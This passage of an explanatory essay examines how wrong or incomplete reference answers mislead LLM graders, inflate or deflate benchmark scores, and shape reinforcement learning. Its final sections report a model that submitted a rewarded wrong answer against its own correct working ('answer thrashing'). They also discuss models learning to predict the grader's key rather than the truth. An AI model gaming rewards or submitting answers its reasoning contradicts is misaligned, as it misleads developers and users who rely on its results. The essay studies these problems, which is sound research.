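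The same thing happens with proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave cheap and expensive models the reference solution and asked them to grade 200 olympiad proofs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS and $32.45 with Opus.

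These percentages overstate the graders' skill, because a rule that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time. The 87.5% was also GPT-OSS's best result in four runs, which averaged 85.1%. GPT-OSS was still within five percentage points of Opus by Grayzel's statistical test. Opus was better at ranking the proofs by quality, which matters if the grader has to award partial credit.

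Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap graders without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the strongest models. A reference solution seems to supply what the weaker grader can't work out alone. Grayzel therefore doesn't claim that cheap graders would be as good without one, and unsolved problems have no reference solution. Even when a proof had to pass all three cheap models in the study, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

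### False solutions

A grader that relies on the reference will inherit its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers to be wrong but look similar. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. Agreement was 0.50 when the reference answered an unrelated question, so a plausible wrong answer was much worse than an irrelevant one.

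*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and three people marked them. Five models then marked the same responses with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having a model change the correct answer mechanically, for example by reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten. Error here is the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

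| | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, error | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, error | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Average mark of all five models, error | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |
| Average mark of all five models, rank correlation | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The false solution more than doubled the average error, and most of the increase came from good responses. On the 652 questions where the human marker had given full marks, the models' errors ranged from about 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or the correct one, and from 0.29 to 0.60 with the false one. The models often gave almost no marks to a correct response because it differed from the false solution.

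However, the models still ranked the responses roughly correctly. Wrong responses already had low scores, and correct responses kept some of their marks, so the better responses usually still scored higher. This doesn't help much in reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, where a correct response that doesn't match the reference answer earns nothing.

The models may have deferred to the false solution partly because their instructions told them to mark strictly by it. They also had to give a mark before writing any reasoning, so they had little chance to check the physics. A grader that could work through the problem first might reject the false solution more often. Krumdick and colleagues did observe graders that recognised a wrong reference and still marked the response correctly, but most of the correct marks given against a wrong reference came from mistakes in comparing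 the response with the reference.

*RefGrader* makes this kind of deference explicit. Its grader finds the reference solution closest to the student's approach, divides it into steps, and counts any contradiction between the reference and the student's proof as the student's error. This is sensible if the reference is right, but if it contains a false step, a grader following the method would mark down a student who avoids that step.

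### Incomplete references

A reference can also be correct but leave out other correct answers. This can't happen with the AIME, where every answer is one integer, but it can happen when a problem asks for an example or has several valid forms of answer. The clearest measurements come from general-knowledge questions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers and compared their judgements with an exact match against a list of accepted answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The lists omitted some correct answers and contained some errors, and exact matching also missed paraphrases.

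A language model grader doesn't fix the problem if it sees only the same list of reference answers. On 26 correct answers that a data set had labelled wrong, graders that saw only this list gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Graders that also saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave averages of 0.65 to 0.78. Matches were much more reliable than mismatches. Among 624 answers, a grader that saw only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

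These one-sided errors can also change which methods developers choose. Feng and colleagues used the labels to choose rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is right. The chosen rules looked better than leaving the confidence unchanged when tested with exact-match labels, but worse when tested with human labels. With the chosen rules, a system that accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.8 would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 answers, while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. The effect was smaller and uncertain when they repeated the experiment on new questions.

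### Errors in real answer keys

Benchmarks can contain wrong reference answers that no one planted. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

Harder problems are more difficult to check, even for specialists. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags appeared to be right. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the version released in June corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the research-level tier. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) had errors.

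Scores are now high on the corrected problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, before the correction.

Corrections to the problems can explain only part of the rise from below 10% to 88%. Tier 4 had about 50 problems, so Opus 4.5 had solved at most four. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems without getting credit, its score on the new version would have been about 40% at most. The rest must come from the newer model or from differences in how Epoch AI ran it.

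### Physics tests after expert review

In September 2026, physicists reported an even larger problem with tests in their own field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers review responses that six tests had marked wrong, along with the questions and reference solutions. They sorted 308 failures by cause. The question or its reference was at fault in 194 cases (63%), the grader in 95 (31%), and the model in only 19 (6%). The experts then corrected or removed the faulty material, and the researchers tested the models again. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol:

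| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the failures came from grading programs that failed to match equivalent answers. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball resting on top. If each ball weighs P, the reference answer is √6·P/18. The model answered P/(3√6), which becomes the reference answer when the top and bottom are multiplied by √6. The grader measured how much one formula would have to change to become the other, and gave no credit.

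On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose because the experts removed 86 faulty questions, not because the model received credit for more answers. It answered an average of about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly, and about 91 of the 116 that remained. Removing the faulty questions was reasonable, since they are a poor measure of ability, but the higher score doesn't show that the model would have solved sound versions of them.

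On HLE-Physics and the three tests from public sources, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of an earlier run, so they could not find cases where the model had matched a wrong key or reached a right answer by bad reasoning. The review was therefore much better at finding undeserved failures than undeserved successes. The experts also saw the models' responses while judging, so they may have anchored on those responses as graders anchor on a reference answer.

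CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, provides a cleaner comparison. The experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's response, repaired 29 and removed only one. The score rose by 26 points under the same grading method, although the repairs required judgement and could have made some questions easier.

The CritPt comparison is less direct because the official solutions are secret. The experts derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. With those solutions and a different grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before anyone changed a problem statement. Most of the increase from the published 32.3% therefore came from differences in the answer keys, the grading or the choice of problems, not from clearer wording. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic had independently reported expert corrections to CritPt.

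Wrong answer keys can also make differences between models look smaller. If no model can earn credit on a third of the questions, a 30-point gap on the other questions becomes a 20-point gap overall. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 14.6 to 32.9 points after the corrections, though only GPT-5.6-Sol had tools.

### The wrong-key ceiling

Errors in an answer key limit how high a model can score honestly. Suppose 10 of the 100 reference answers for a test are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, because ten of its answers don't match the key. A model that copies the key scores 100. If a model scores 97, it must have matched at least seven wrong answers, which suggests that it has seen the key.

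More generally, let w be the share of wrong keys, p the model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and m the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. Its expected score is

M = (1 − w)·p + w·m.

If 10% of the keys are wrong (w = 0.1), and a model answers every question with a correct key correctly (p = 1) but matches none of the wrong keys (m = 0), M is 0.90. To reach 0.97 with the same p, the model has to match 70% of the wrong keys (m = 0.7). If it is right on only 95% of the questions with correct keys, M can't exceed 0.955 even if it matches every wrong key.

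This works only if a model is unlikely to match a wrong key without having seen it. If a model had an independent 10% chance of matching each wrong answer, it would match at least seven of ten wrong answers about once in 110,000 tries. With a 50% chance, it would do so 17% of the time. The chance could be that high if the person who wrote the key made a tempting mistake that models also make. It could also be high if a language model wrote the key, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench, and a related model with the same weaknesses is being tested.

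A lenient grader would also undermine the inference. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, the grading models still gave correct responses about 40% to 71% of the available marks, on average, when the reference solution was false. If the graders in the 100-question example did the same, a flawless solver would gain another four to seven points and score 94 to 97 without seeing the key. The ceiling is therefore much more reliable when a program compares final answers exactly.

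The count of wrong keys also has to be accurate, and a faulty question can still have a correct key. The experts found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark. If models could earn no credit on those 30, the highest possible score would be 40%, yet GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on the original test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.5% without tools, so it can't have looked up the answers during the test. Many of the faults were probably missing assumptions that a model could guess. The answers may also have been in the models' training data, but the scores alone don't show this.

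An audit of only the model's failures can't provide the number either. If the model's answer matches a wrong key, the grader marks it correct and the auditors never check it. They need to review every question, or a random sample, without knowing which of the model's answers match the key.

The questions with wrong keys are more informative than the total score because they work as an unplanned wrong-answer control. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, especially unusual ones that other strong models don't give, exposure to the key is a good explanation. Epoch AI has confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the original FrontierMath problems and solutions, so Epoch AI could compare how often OpenAI's models and other developers' models give the old wrong answers. A low rate wouldn't rule out a leak, because a model might use the key only on problems it can't solve.

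### Training against a wrong key

A wrong reference answer can do more damage in training, where it changes the model as well as its score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case of what it calls "answer thrashing". The correct answer to a training problem was 24, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48. In its chain of thought, the model calculated 24 but repeatedly wrote 48. It noted the contradiction, went back and forth between the two answers, and finally submitted 48.

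Under GRPO, a single wrong key could produce such a habit. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a problem whose correct answer is 24 but whose key says 48. If all 16 answer 24, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one answers 48, it scores about +3.87 and the 15 correct responses score about −0.26 each. A wrong key is therefore harmless until a response happens to match it, and the update then favours that response more strongly the rarer its answer is in the group.

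Answer thrashing differs from rationalisation because the derivation openly contradicts the submitted answer, so a reader of the chain of thought could see that 48 didn't come from the working. With more training on the same key, a model might also learn to write working that ends in 48, as the models trained on disguised answers in Big-Math did. This single case shows that a faulty key can override a correct derivation, but not how often this happens.

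Faulty questions can also reward a model for reasoning about the grader instead of the problem. One CritPt question is about the lowest energy of a certain magnetic model, but it doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use for the interactions between particles, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. An AI model in training can't ask which convention was meant, as a physicist would at work, so it earns more reward if it predicts the one the question writer meant.

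Students do this in exams too, and guessing a writer's convention is often a useful skill. But a model is rewarded for predicting the key even when the key is wrong. The reward favours the answer a with the highest P(a is in the key | question), while the developer wants the one with the highest P(a is correct | question). These are the same answer when the key is reliable. When it isn't, a model can get more reward by considering which answer the grader will accept, including mistakes that question writers tend to make.

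Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on flawed tests can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. They advise developers to assume that some keys are wrong and use training methods that can tolerate those errors. A simple precaution is to set aside problems on which several strong models give the same answer but it differs from the key. Someone still has to check the answer before replacing the key, because related models can share a mistake, and a correct key is most likely to differ from all their answers on the hardest problems. Krumdick and colleagues found that the checker needn't write a reference from scratch, since references written by GPT-4o and verified by people worked nearly as well as those written by experts.
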